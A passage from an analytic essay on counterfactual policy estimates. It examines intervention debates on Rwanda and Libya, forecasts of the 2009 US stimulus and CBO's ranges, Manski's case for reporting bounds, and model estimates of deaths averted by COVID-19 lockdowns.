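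The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, spent almost six months reviewing the operation after it failed. He found "no intelligence evidence" that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join the invaders (National Security Archive, 2026), so the 25 percent estimate was false precision. Six weeks before that estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that "considerable local support" could "probably be expected", with no better evidence. Neither paper included a statement of confidence. A planner who had to write one next to the 25 percent would have had to explain why a million Cubans could be expected to help.

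## Lives that intervention could have saved in Rwanda and Libya

On 6 April 1994, unknown attackers shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, as it approached the capital, Kigali. Within hours, extremists from the country's Hutu majority began murdering moderate Hutu politicians and members of the Tutsi minority. In about three months, they and their militias killed at least half a million people. The United Nations had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, and withdrew most of them. Many people have argued that a few thousand well-armed troops could have stopped the genocide.

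The baseline here is what actually happened, so researchers can at least try to count the deaths. They have to imagine the intervention, and their estimates depend heavily on who they assume sends which troops, and when.

### Five thousand troops

Scott Feil, an American army colonel, made the best-known case for intervention in *Preventing Genocide* (1998), a report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. He believed that a modern force of 5,000, drawn mainly from one country and sent to Rwanda between 7 and 21 April, "could have significantly altered the outcome of the conflict". More specifically, he thought it could have stemmed the violence around the capital and prevented its spread to the countryside. The stronger claim that 5,000 troops could have prevented most of the killing is easily mistaken for Feil's own finding, but it comes from the report's epigraph, in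 which two US senators tell President Clinton what Dallaire had claimed.

The report's wording becomes more certain, from early force that "might have succeeded" in the subtitle to a rapid arrival that "would have changed the political calculations of the participants" in the conclusions. Neither passage includes an estimate of how many lives early force could have saved.

The evidence was mostly professional judgment, informed by some experience in Rwanda. Ten generals, including Dallaire, met at Georgetown University in January 1997 to assess his thesis. One panelist had watched how Rwandans reacted to the European troops who evacuated foreigners in April 1994 and to the French force that arrived in June, and he thought a determined modern force had no difficulty controlling the violence. The French saved thousands of people without losing a soldier, and Dallaire's last 450 peacekeepers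 protected thousands more in Kigali. But none of these forces had tried to stop the killing across the country in its first two weeks.

The panel broadly agreed on the size of the force and the two-week window, but some members disagreed with Dallaire about what the troops should do. Dallaire wanted to proceed in phases, starting with two battalions in Kigali and a third moving down the eastern side of the country. He expected the Rwandan Patriotic Front, the Tutsi-led rebel army, to stop fighting the government once the massacres ended. Several panelists doubted this because the rebels were winning. They wanted the whole force to arrive at once and halt all violence, including the rebel advance. The two plans are separate alternative actions, even though they use the same number of troops. The second would have put those troops in the way of the army whose victory did most to stop the genocide.

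Feil's dates also allow very different results. A force that reached Rwanda on 7 April would have found nearly all the eventual victims alive. By 21 April this was no longer the case, and the dispute centered on how many had already been killed.

### Kuperman's arithmetic

In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001), the political scientist Alan Kuperman rejects the idea that a small force could have prevented most of the killing. He had set out the calculation a year earlier in a magazine article. Each step is clear enough that readers can easily see where they might object.

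Kuperman first argues that Clinton could not have ordered troops in to stop a genocide before about 20 April, because he could not have known that one was under way. Early press reports described a civil war that the Tutsi side was winning, and most of them came from Kigali, home to only about 4 percent of the population. On 18 April the New York Times was still reporting 20,000 deaths, about a tenth of the true number by Kuperman's estimate. Human Rights Watch first raised the prospect of genocide on 19 April.

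Separating two armies, policing Kigali and protecting people in the countryside would have taken about 13,500 troops, plus support. The force and its equipment, including 200 helicopters, would have weighed about 26,550 tons. Rwanda has no coast, so all of this would have had to arrive by air, and Kuperman thought 800 tons a day was an optimistic rate for the region's few airfields. At that rate, the airlift alone would have taken about 33 days (26,550 / 800), and the whole deployment about 40. Troops could have moved into the countryside before the last planes landed, so he estimated that they would have stopped the large-scale killing between 15 and 25 May.

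Feil also estimated the airlift needed, putting it at 90 to 100 long-range flights for his lighter force. The two men disagreed more about how many Tutsi would still have been alive when the airlift ended than about whether it was possible.

Kuperman extrapolated from the 1991 census to estimate that about 650,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda before the genocide. Aid organizations identified some 150,000 survivors, which leaves about 500,000 dead. He rejects a higher estimate of one million Tutsi, which would raise the toll to about 850,000. Most Tutsi had fled their homes for churches, schools and stadiums, where they could hold off crowds armed with clubs and machetes. But from about 13 April, soldiers and police arrived with rifles and grenades. Kuperman used survivors' accounts of when these refuges fell to estimate that about 250,000 Tutsi were dead by 21 April. By the end of the month, only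 about 300,000 were left alive.

He estimated that if the large force had stopped the killing in the second half of May, 275,000 Tutsi would have survived instead of 150,000, so the intervention would have saved 125,000. He made the same calculation for smaller operations.

| Alternative action, ordered about 20 April | Large-scale killing stops | Lives saved | Share of Tutsi deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
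| About 15,000 troops across Rwanda | 15–25 May | 125,000 | 25% |
| About 6,000 troops in the south and west, away from the civil war | By 11 May in that zone | 100,000 | 20% |
| Air power only, from neighboring countries | No date given | 75,000 | 15% |

The middle option saves four-fifths as many people as the largest one with less than half the troops, because a lighter force arrives sooner and goes where most of the Tutsi lived. The figure for air power deserves less weight than its place in the table suggests, because Kuperman simply assumed that air patrols might have prevented half of the about 150,000 Tutsi deaths after late April. Even his figure for a brigade varies between sources, and the magazine Reason reports it as 75,000.

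Kuperman is much more hopeful about reinforcing the peacekeepers several months before the genocide, as Belgium urged in January and February 1994. The United States and Britain blocked the proposal. He thinks about 5,000 well-equipped troops already in place, with authority to use force, would have had a good chance of averting the genocide. So a force of roughly the size Feil had in mind might have saved nearly all the victims or only about a fifth of them, depending on when it was sent.

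### The dispute over deterrence

Alison Des Forges, a consultant to Human Rights Watch who had written a detailed history of the genocide, wrote the sharpest reply. *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (Des Forges, 2000) argued that American officials knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal agenda were taking control. A State Department briefing on 8 April showed that they also knew Hutu soldiers were killing Tutsi and that the violence had spread beyond the capital. Three months earlier, a CIA study had predicted half a million deaths if violence resumed.

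Kuperman answered that only one of the CIA study's three scenarios predicted killing on that scale, and that such low-level papers rarely reach a president. He pointed out that Des Forges had published an article on Rwanda on 17 April 1994 without mentioning the possibility of genocide. When she objected that he had exaggerated the speed of the slaughter, he quoted her own book, where she put the death toll after two weeks in the "hundreds of thousands".

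Kuperman seems to have had the stronger argument about the speed of the killing. The date on which Washington knew is harder to settle, but it matters less than the heated argument suggests. If Clinton had ordered the same large force on 8 April, it would have stopped the killing between 3 and 13 May by Kuperman's timetable, twelve days sooner than with the later order. He estimates that about 300,000 Tutsi were still alive in late April and that 275,000 would have survived with the later order. The earlier order would therefore have saved only about 25,000 more, because a heavy division would have arrived too late in either case.

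The result changes greatly if something faster could have stopped the killing. If the killing had ended everywhere on 21 April, about 400,000 Tutsi would have survived, and the intervention would have saved 250,000 people, or half the toll.

Des Forges believed that a faster intervention was possible, because the roughly 1,000 French and Belgian troops who came to evacuate foreigners could have acted together with the peacekeepers already there. Twice, angry telephone calls from foreign governments were enough to make the genocide's organizers halt attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a hotel in Kigali. Human Rights Watch describes how the organizers used two weeks of foreign inaction to persuade other Rwandans that the genocide would succeed, and so recruit more killers. If that is right, the death toll in April depended partly on what outsiders did, and Kuperman cannot treat it as fixed until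 the troops in his scenario land.

Kuperman agrees that the killers usually avoided mass slaughter in front of foreign witnesses, but he argues that they held back to avoid provoking an intervention, and that announcing one would have removed that reason. Militias did try to wipe out the remaining Tutsi before the rebels could reach them. The evacuation troops were also outnumbered five to one in Kigali, and about 95 percent of Rwandans lived in the countryside.

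The two sides disagree about whether the announcement alone would have saved lives or led to more deaths. What happened at a hotel where foreign governments were watching is weak evidence of what would have happened at a village church they had never heard of. The militias' race against the rebels is better evidence, though the militias may have feared the rebels more than they would have feared a foreign force that offered to accept their surrender. Kuperman's claim that "at most one-fourth" of the victims could have been saved seems too firm. A range that allowed for both views would run from about 250,000 lives saved, if an announcement on 21 April had stopped the killing at once, to a negative number, if it had led the militias to kill people who in fact survived.

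### Feasibility and result

Separating what an intervention could have done from what it would have done makes much of this argument easier to follow. What it could have done depends on whether there were enough troops and planes, and whether they could have reached Kigali and fought there. Military officers know a good deal about such questions and can check their answers against past airlifts. What it would have done also depends on how the killers, the rebels and frightened civilians would have reacted, and Feil's generals had no special expertise on that. One of them conceded that a force can quell violence and sometimes make a political solution possible, "but it does not guarantee it".

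A claim about feasibility still has to name who would act. According to an American diplomat's account in The Foreign Service Journal (2019), the United Nations took more than a month to expand its mandate in Rwanda and another three months to get the troops and equipment there. A Security Council vote for 5,000 troops in April would therefore have been a very different action from an order to an American airborne brigade. An estimate of what that order would have achieved assumes that Clinton gave it, so his reluctance to give it is no objection to the estimate. The UN's slowness, however, is a reason to doubt that a Security Council vote would have had the same effect.

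Dallaire asked for 5,000 more troops on 10 April. A careful adviser to Clinton, knowing what Kuperman later worked out, might have written: "If you order an American brigade of 5,000 to Rwanda today, it can probably begin major operations around 20 April. By then about 250,000 Tutsi will be dead. We expect the brigade to save some of the further 250,000 who would otherwise die, but we have low confidence in any figure because we do not know whether the killers will stop or speed up when they hear it is coming." Nobody had those death tolls on 10 April, but the adviser could still have stated the arrival date and the uncertainty about the killers' response.

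### The threat to Benghazi

In Libya the intervention took place, so the dispute is about what would have happened without it. In March 2011 the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, advanced on Benghazi, a rebel-held city of nearly 700,000 people. American, French and British aircraft began striking Gaddafi's forces on 19 March, and those forces did not take the city.

In *President Obama's Speech on Libya*, delivered on 28 March, Obama (2011) said "we knew" that if the United States waited one more day, Benghazi "could suffer a massacre". "Could" would have been true even if the chance was 5 percent. But later in the speech he listed "prevent a massacre" among the coalition's accomplishments and said it had "intervened to stop a massacre". If the chance of a massacre without air strikes was 30 percent, the strikes removed that risk, but there was a 70 percent chance that no massacre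 would have happened anyway. According to The Nation's *The UK's Devastating New Report on NATO's Regime-Change War in Libya*, Obama had also mixed certain and uncertain wording on 18 March, when he warned that Gaddafi "would commit atrocities" and that "many thousands could die".

The British House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee later reviewed the judgment in its report *Libya*, published on 14 September 2016. In passages quoted by Salon's *U.K. Parliament report details how NATO’s 2011 war in Libya was based* (2016), the Committee found that the idea that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi was "not supported by the available evidence", and that the threat to civilians had been "presented with unjustified certainty".

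The second finding, about confidence, is easier to accept. The first rejects a claim about what would have happened, whereas Obama spoke on 28 March only of what could have happened, so strictly speaking both can be right. They also concern different outcomes, since a battle for a large city could have killed thousands of civilians through shelling and hunger without anyone ordering a massacre.

The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015) records testimony from two specialists, George Joffé of King's College London and the analyst Alison Pargeter. Their testimony included the judgment that the fear of a massacre was "vastly overstated" and the argument that Gaddafi's depleted forces could hardly have carried one out. If that argument about feasibility is sound, it settles the matter whatever Gaddafi intended. But Pargeter also said that it was difficult to know exactly what was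 going on at the time and that Gaddafi had always been rather unpredictable, which should lower confidence in a reassuring forecast as much as in an alarming one.

Defenders of the intervention responded to both points. The British government said that Gaddafi had "the means and motivation to carry out his threats" and that the action had "undoubtedly" saved civilian lives, according to The New Arab's *Britain on the defensive over 'failed Libya intervention'*. Liam Fox, the defence secretary in 2011, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the threat was clear, and that attitudes might have changed if Gaddafi had pulled his forces back west. In The National, the analyst H. A. Hellyer argued that the Committee had underestimated Gaddafi, and that his forces' response to the uprising had already shown what kind of ruler he was.

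The Independent's editorial *Are our MPs really saying we should have left the citizens of* called the report a classic example of the wisdom of hindsight. That is a fair worry about some of the report's criticisms, but less so about this one. The Committee was asking whether the evidence available in March 2011 supported the claim, and very little that has happened since shows what Gaddafi's troops would have done in Benghazi.

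### Evidence that could have separated the two views

Obama cited Gaddafi's threats to show "no mercy" and to go door to door. But a ruler who only wants the rebels to flee also has reason to make such threats. They are strong evidence that Gaddafi planned a massacre only if a ruler who is planning one is much more likely to make them than one who isn't.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent chance that Gaddafi intends a massacre. If he would threaten one 90 percent of the time if he intends it and 60 percent of the time if he doesn't, the threat raises the analyst's estimate to only 39 percent (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42)). Suppose also that his troops have just retaken another rebel town, and that mass reprisals there are 70 percent likely if he intends a massacre in Benghazi and 10 percent likely if he doesn't. A reliable report of reprisals would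 raise the estimate from 39 percent to about 82 percent, and a reliable report that there were none would lower it from 39 percent to about 18 percent.

The conduct of Gaddafi's troops in retaken towns was better evidence than his speeches. He had offered safety to rebels who laid down their arms, and investigators could have tried to find out what happened to those who accepted. They could also have looked at who was dying elsewhere, since a high share of women and children among the dead would suggest indiscriminate attacks. Intercepted orders would have been better still, and an estimate of how many troops were near Benghazi would have helped show whether they could control the city. Obama did report that Gaddafi's forces had shelled towns, attacked hospitals and cut off the water to hundreds of thousands of people in Misurata. These acts make heavy civilian deaths in Benghazi more likely,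 but they are weaker evidence that there would have been a deliberate massacre.

Ministers could not have collected all of this in a few days, but they needed only a probability and an honest account of where it came from, not proof that a massacre was coming. Euronews (2016) quotes a description of the assessment they received as "a blood-curdling assessment as to what was going to happen in Benghazi", influenced by the memory of Srebrenica. "Was going to" is stronger than "could" or "would". A better assessment might have read: "If we do not strike by 20 March, we think there is a 30 percent chance that Gaddafi's forces will kill more than 1,000 civilians in Benghazi within a month, and a smaller chance that they will do so deliberately. With air strikes the chance is about 5 percent. Our confidence is low because we know what he has said but not what he has ordered." The figures are made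 up, but a minister could reasonably have voted for air strikes at 30 percent.

That vote would have covered only the first days of what became a seven-month campaign. A witness told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the strikes had prevented the potential massacre of "thousands, if not tens of thousands", but also thought the coalition should then have paused and tried to negotiate. We can't use the lives saved by stopping an advance on Benghazi to judge whether it was better to fight on until Gaddafi fell, because the alternative was a pause with Benghazi already safe.

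According to BusinessDay, the Committee concluded that political engagement "might have delivered civilian protection, regime change and reform at lesser cost". It gave no probability for this, although it had just criticized the government for claiming too much. It added that Britain and its allies would not have lost anything if engagement had failed. But if they had tried engagement instead of the March air strikes, the people of Benghazi would have borne the risk of failure, and the Committee could dismiss that risk only if it was sure what Gaddafi would have done.

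## US unemployment with and without the 2009 stimulus

On 10 January 2009, ten days before Barack Obama took office, two of his economic advisers, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, published a forecast of what his plan to revive the American economy would do. Romer was about to chair the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and Bernstein was about to become the vice president's economist. The country had lost nearly 2.6 million jobs since December 2007. Romer and Bernstein assessed a package of spending and tax cuts costing slightly more than $775 billion, and drew a chart with two curves showing the projected unemployment rate with and without the plan.

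The chart showed estimated outcomes both with and without the plan, and it gave dates, unlike the Joint Chiefs' memo on Cuba. With the plan, unemployment would peak at about 8 percent in 2009 and fall to 7.0 percent by the last quarter of 2010. Without it, unemployment would peak at about 9 percent in 2010 and still be 8.8 percent at the end of that year. The estimated impact at the end of 2010 was therefore a reduction of 1.8 percentage points.

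In February 2009, Congress passed a similar plan, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. Unemployment reached 10 percent that October, one percentage point above the peak of the "without" curve, and was still about 9.5 percent in the last quarter of 2010.

### Where the two curves came from

Romer and Bernstein estimated the stimulus's effect on jobs in two steps. They first used multipliers, which express how much a dollar of government spending or tax cuts adds to economic output. They averaged the multipliers from a private forecasting firm and the Federal Reserve's main model. On these averages, government purchases worth 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) would raise GDP by 1.05 percent in the first quarter and by 1.57 percent after two years. Tax cuts of the same size would have no effect at first, because they add to output only once people spend the money, but would raise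 GDP by 0.99 percent after two years. Applying these multipliers to the whole package, they estimated that GDP would be 3.7 percent higher at the end of 2010 than without it.

The second step was a rule of thumb that each extra 1 percent of GDP brings about a million jobs. That gave 3,675,000 jobs.

In the text, Romer and Bernstein warned of "significant margins of error" and thought the uncertainty was higher than normal because the recession was unusual in its causes and severity. They gave a range of 3.3 to 4.1 million jobs. They added in an endnote that some private forecasters expected unemployment to reach 11 percent if the government did nothing.

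None of this was on the chart, which had one line for each scenario. Adding the range from the text would not have helped much, because it covered only the plan's impact. The baseline had no range, although the endnote shows that forecasters disagreed about it by about two points, more than the plan's entire estimated impact.

Before the law passed, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2 February 2009) also objected that the multipliers came from periods very different from early 2009, and that the analysis offered "no useful standard" for measuring the results. A year later, the plan's opponents were measuring its results against the chart.

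### One observed number and two unknowns

When the government reported that unemployment was still 10 percent in December 2009, House Republicans published *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010), with a subtitle announcing that the data showed the stimulus had failed to deliver on its promises about jobs. The forecast had certainly failed. Whether the plan had failed is a separate question, because

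Observed unemployment = baseline + impact of the plan

and only the left-hand side is known. Any number of pairs add up to 9.5 percent, the rate at the end of 2010.

| | Without the plan | Impact of the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer and Bernstein's forecast | 8.8% | −1.8 points | 7.0% |
| A helpful plan in a worse recession | 11.3% | −1.8 points | 9.5% |
| A useless plan | 9.5% | 0 | 9.5% |

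In the second row, the plan worked exactly as its designers predicted, and their only error was about the recession. In the third, they were somewhat wrong about the recession and entirely wrong about the plan's effect. Observed unemployment is the same in both rows.

Anyone who compares actual unemployment with the "without" curve assumes that the curve was right. If unemployment would have been 8.8 percent without the plan, then the plan raised it by 0.7 points. That is a much stronger claim than that the plan failed to lower unemployment as much as forecast, and it relies on the half of the forecast that had no error range.

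The miss is still some evidence that the plan lowered unemployment by less than forecast. How much to reduce the estimate depends on how uncertain the baseline and the impact estimate each were beforehand. Suppose a reader in January 2009 thought that the baseline was typically off by 2 points and the impact estimate by 1 point, with independent, normally distributed errors. She should then divide the 2.5-point miss in proportion to the squares of those errors, or four to one, attributing 2 points to the baseline and half a point to the impact. She would conclude that the plan lowered unemployment by about 1.3 points instead of 1.8. A reader who had trusted the baseline more would reduce the estimate further.

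The baseline can also be checked without knowing the plan's impact. Unemployment was already above 8 percent in February 2009, the month the law passed, when hardly any of the money could have reached anyone. The "with" curve was not supposed to rise much above that level, so at least part of the error came from underestimating how bad the recession already was.

A better summary might have read: "Without the plan, we expect unemployment of between 8 and 11 percent at the end of 2010. We expect the plan to lower it by between 0.5 and 2 points, whatever the level turns out to be. We have low confidence in the first range, and unemployment with the plan could easily exceed our central forecast for unemployment without it." The range for the impact is invented. The administration needed the summary's last sentence a year later, though it would have been awkward to print while asking Congress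 for $775 billion.

### The Congressional Budget Office's low and high estimates

The law required companies and governments that received money to report how many jobs it funded, and required the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes budgets for Congress, to comment on those reports. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* (2014) explains why the number of jobs reported differs from the number the law created. Some of the workers would have had jobs anyway. The reports also missed jobs at lower-level subcontractors and at the shops and restaurants where newly paid workers spent their wages. And they covered only about a fifth of the money, because people and companies that received tax cuts didn't have to file them.

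The agency therefore estimated the impact with multipliers, as Romer and Bernstein had, but used a low and a high value for each type of measure. A dollar of federal purchases added between 50 cents and $2.50 to output, and a dollar of a one-year tax cut for higher-income people added between 10 and 60 cents. It multiplied these values by the dollars spent on each measure, then converted the resulting output into employment.

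CBO estimated that in the last quarter of 2010 the law had raised the number of people employed by between 0.6 and 3.5 million and lowered unemployment by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. Romer and Bernstein's figure of 1.8 points is near the top of that unemployment range. Their jobs figure is slightly above the range for people employed, but within CBO's range of 0.9 to 4.9 million full-time-equivalent jobs, which also counts longer hours for people already working.

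These estimates suggest two ways to split the 2.5-point miss between the baseline forecast and the law's predicted impact. If the low estimate is right, unemployment without the law would have been 9.8 percent, so the forecast was off by 1 point on the baseline and 1.5 points on the impact. If the high estimate is right, the baseline was 11.4 percent, and the entire miss came from underestimating the recession.

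More years of data did little to settle which was closer. CBO wrote that isolating the law's effects would require knowing the path the economy would have taken without it: "Because that path cannot be observed, the new data add only limited information." CBO repeated the passage word for word in its report on 2014, five years after the law passed.

This range is a much more honest way to report an impact than a single curve, but it needs careful reading. It reflects disagreement over which multipliers are right, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, which shrinks as the pollster interviews more people. The range therefore expresses some of the structural uncertainty (uncertainty about whether a model's assumptions are right), which an epidemic model's error range can leave out. But it excludes the useless plan in the table above, because the low multipliers are all greater than zero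 and so can't produce an estimate of no jobs. An economist who thinks that government borrowing displaces as much private spending as it adds would reject the low estimate as well as the high one.

The White House, meanwhile, kept publishing a single figure. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2014) estimated that the law had saved or created an average of 1.6 million jobs a year from 2009 to 2012. CBO's full-time-equivalent figures for the same four years average between 0.5 and 2.7 million, with the White House figure at the midpoint. Someone who read only the White House estimate would not have known that the true number could be less than a third as large.

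### Comparing states

No one can observe the United States in 2009 without the stimulus, but states received different amounts of money and can be compared with each other. *Does State Fiscal Relief during Recessions Increase Employment?* (Chodorow-Reich, Feiveson and colleagues, 2012) used these differences to estimate the effect of one part of the stimulus law, $88 billion in aid to state governments. The aid came through Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes, which the states and the federal government fund together.

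Comparing states that received more aid with states that received less would be misleading, for the same reason that sanctions seemed to cause wars in the invented disputes at the start. States in worse economic trouble tended to receive more, so the aid would look less effective than it was. The researchers instead used the part of the aid that depended on how much each state spent on Medicaid before the recession. When Washington raised its share of Medicaid costs, states with large programs got more money, regardless of how badly the recession hit them. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument, and it works somewhat like random assignment.

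According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a progressive research group, each extra $100,000 of aid produced 3.8 job-years (a job-year is one job lasting one year), or about $26,000 per job-year. CBPP equates this with a multiplier of about 2, which is above CBO's range of 0.4 to 1.8 for this type of aid.

This is better evidence than the national unemployment rate because it uses the other states to estimate what would have happened without the aid. It is hard to reconcile with the view that this aid did nothing. But it assumes that states with large Medicaid programs would otherwise have had the same employment trends as the rest. These states also differ in other ways. If their housing markets were stronger, for example, the estimate would include jobs that the aid didn't create.

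The comparison also measures only how much better one state did than another, so it misses anything that affected all the states equally. The national impact would be smaller than the comparison suggests if the prospect of higher federal taxes made people everywhere spend less, and larger if workers in one state spent their wages on goods from another. The $88 billion was only about a tenth of the total cost, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of highway spending or tax credits. Applying 3.8 job-years per $100,000 to the whole $88 billion gives about 3.3 million job-years, but that figure assumes that these problems cancel out.

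### Manski's case for bounds

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) criticized exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. CBO was his main example. Although it reported a sixfold range for the stimulus, in March 2010 it told Congress that the pending health care law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, with no range at all. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, replied that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion, also without a range. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes". The two estimates differed because they started from different assumptions, not because either side had made an arithmetic error, and a reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell which assumptions caused the difference.

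He proposes that analysts start with the weakest assumptions, report the result as bounds (the lowest and highest values the evidence allows), and then show how each further assumption narrows the bounds. Under his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions yield stronger conclusions that deserve less belief.

A small invented example illustrates the method. Of 1,000 unemployed people, 400 join a training program. A year later, 60 percent of those who joined have jobs, compared with 50 percent of the 600 who didn't. What is the difference between the employment rate if everyone joined and the rate if no one did?

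If everyone had joined, we know that 240 people would have jobs, but not how the 600 who didn't join would have done, so the employment rate could be anywhere from 24 to 84 percent. If no one had joined, we know that 300 people would have jobs, but not how the 400 who did join would have done, so the rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The impact is therefore between 24 − 70 = −46 and 84 − 30 = +54 percentage points. Further assumptions about who joined narrow this range.

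| Assumption about those who joined | Impact on the employment rate |
|---|---|
| None | −46 to +54 points |
| They had worse prospects than the others, with or without training | +10 to +54 points |
| They had better prospects than the others, with or without training | −46 to +10 points |
| They were a random selection | +10 points |

Every row uses the same data. Most published studies would report only the last row, perhaps with a margin for sampling error. The table shows that an official who wants to know whether the program works should find out how it chose its trainees.

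Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin found this pattern in real records of young offenders in Utah. They wanted to learn whether confinement makes reoffending more likely than treatment outside an institution does. Without any assumptions, they could conclude very little. The data suggested that confining everyone would increase reoffending if judges chose whichever sentence was less likely to lead to it, but would reduce reoffending if judges confined only the offenders they considered high-risk.

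*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) extends the criticism to studies that rely on instruments. It argues that researchers who use them often replace a policymaker's question with a narrower one they can answer precisely. Some of this criticism applies to the state study, since Congress needed to know about the whole package. But a precise answer about a tenth of the package is still useful to someone deciding on that tenth.

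### "The client needs a point"

When Manski first presented his bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Holtz-Eakin expected Congress to be highly displeased with ranges. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* objects more mildly that most policymakers are more comfortable with a single undisputed number, and that a long list of uncertainties won't necessarily lead to an informed decision.

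Manski answers that ordinary people give sensible probabilities when asked, and that officials are presumably no less capable. British practice supports him. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as a spread of probabilities since 1996, and by 2011 British ministries had to give a central estimate with upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of the laws they proposed. A legislature that needs one official number can still have it, as long as the range appears beside it.

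A wide range of estimates can still tell some officials what to do. CBO's estimates of the stimulus's effect from 2009 to 2013 add up to between 2.1 and 11.4 million full-time-equivalent job-years, at a cost of about $830 billion. If jobs were the only benefit, the law would break even at a value of between about $73,000 and $395,000 per job-year. That assumption is crude, because the money also bought roads and fed people, but it means that an official who thinks a job-year is worth $400,000 should support the law anywhere in CBO's range, and one who would pay only $50,000 should oppose it.

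For an official who values a job-year at $200,000, the law loses $410 billion at the low estimate and gains $1,450 billion at the high estimate, so the estimates don't settle whether to pass it. Manski discusses two rules for such cases. Under the maximin rule, the official chooses the action with the best worst case. That means rejecting the law, because passing it could lose money and rejecting it can't. Under the minimax-regret rule, the official chooses the action that could fall short of the best available choice by the smallest amount. Passing the law could be $410 billion worse than rejecting it, while rejecting it could be $1,450 billion worse than passing it, so the official passes the law.

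Two officials with the same evidence and values can therefore reach opposite decisions, and Manski concedes that neither could call her decision optimal. They would agree if they were given a single estimate, but only because the analyst who chose the multiplier would already have made the decision for them.

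## Deaths averted by the 2020 lockdowns and expected from the 2025 aid cuts

On 16 March 2020, a week before Britain went into lockdown, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team projected that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if there were no control measures and people did not spontaneously change their behavior. The team called this combination unlikely but needed it as a baseline for comparing policies, which was the purpose of its paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. In a press statement quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020), the team's leader, Neil Ferguson, said that policies to slow the epidemic without stopping it "might halve deaths" relative to the 510,000 baseline.

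Nine days later, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000 with the lockdown now in force. Some commentators took this as a retraction. He replied that the two numbers were for different policies, and that without the controls Britain would still see up to about 510,000 deaths. He did not mention that the higher estimate also assumed people would keep filling pubs and trains while hundreds of thousands died, and half a million became a common estimate of how many people would have died without a lockdown.

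Even with that assumption, the estimate depended on the model. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) projected about 350,000 deaths in an unmitigated British epidemic by December 2021.

### From 129,000 deaths to 3.1 million averted

In June 2020, another Imperial team that included Ferguson estimated how many deaths government measures had averted in eleven European countries. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) based their estimate in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* on reported deaths because most infections that spring went untested.

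By 4 May the eleven countries had reported 128,928 deaths. If about 1 percent of infected people die, then 100 deaths today imply about 10,000 infections several weeks ago. The model linked those infections to each other, day by day:

new infections today = R × recent infections, weighted by how infectious those people are today

R, the reproduction number, is how many people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. In the model, each country had its own starting R, and the average across countries was 3.8. R could then change only on days when a government introduced one of five measures: encouraging social distancing, isolating the sick, closing schools, banning public events, or ordering a lockdown. The researchers fitted the size of these changes so that the modeled deaths matched the reported ones. They assumed that each measure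 reduced R by the same percentage everywhere, except that they adjusted the effect of the last measure separately for each country. In the fitted model, R had fallen to an average of 0.66 by early May, and lockdown alone had reduced it by 81 percent.

Flaxman and colleagues estimated the deaths without any measures by running the model again with R held at its starting value until 4 May. The second run produced 3.1 million more deaths than the first, with a 95 percent credible interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million (under the model's assumptions, the difference has a 95 percent probability of being in this range).

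In the second run, about 3.2 million of Europe's 375 million inhabitants, or one in every 116, die by 4 May. The team's totals for infections and deaths imply a fatality rate of about 1 percent, so well over four-fifths of the population must have caught the virus by around the middle of April. This is a very strange scenario, because people keep meeting each other exactly as often as they did in February despite all the infections and deaths.

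This probably helps explain why the interval is so narrow. Once nearly everyone has been infected, a virus that spreads somewhat faster or slower makes little difference to the number of deaths. The interval covers uncertainty about the quantities the model estimates but not structural uncertainty, which here includes how people would have behaved without orders.

Flaxman and colleagues called the run without measures "illustrative only" and acknowledged that R would have fallen somewhat even if governments had done nothing, which made their figure too high in that respect. They also noted that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the fatality rate, which made it too low in another. They still thought the estimate plausible.

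Public summaries simplified the estimate. Imperial College London's press release, *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, kept "may" in its title, but *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), a summary from the university's biomedical research center (Imperial BRC), stated that "lockdown saved around 3.1 million lives", 470,000 of them in Britain. This wording drops the caveat and credits lockdown with the effect of all five measures. According to *The coronavirus response*, a critique of how governments used such models, the Belgian state reportedly cited the article in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

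### Did the last measure get the credit?

Sweden never ordered a lockdown, yet its R also fell below 1. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the original code to see which intervention accounted for this in the model. The model's estimates were that the ban on public events reduced R by 71 percent in Sweden but by less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. It is hard to believe that the same ban worked so much better only in the one country without a lockdown.

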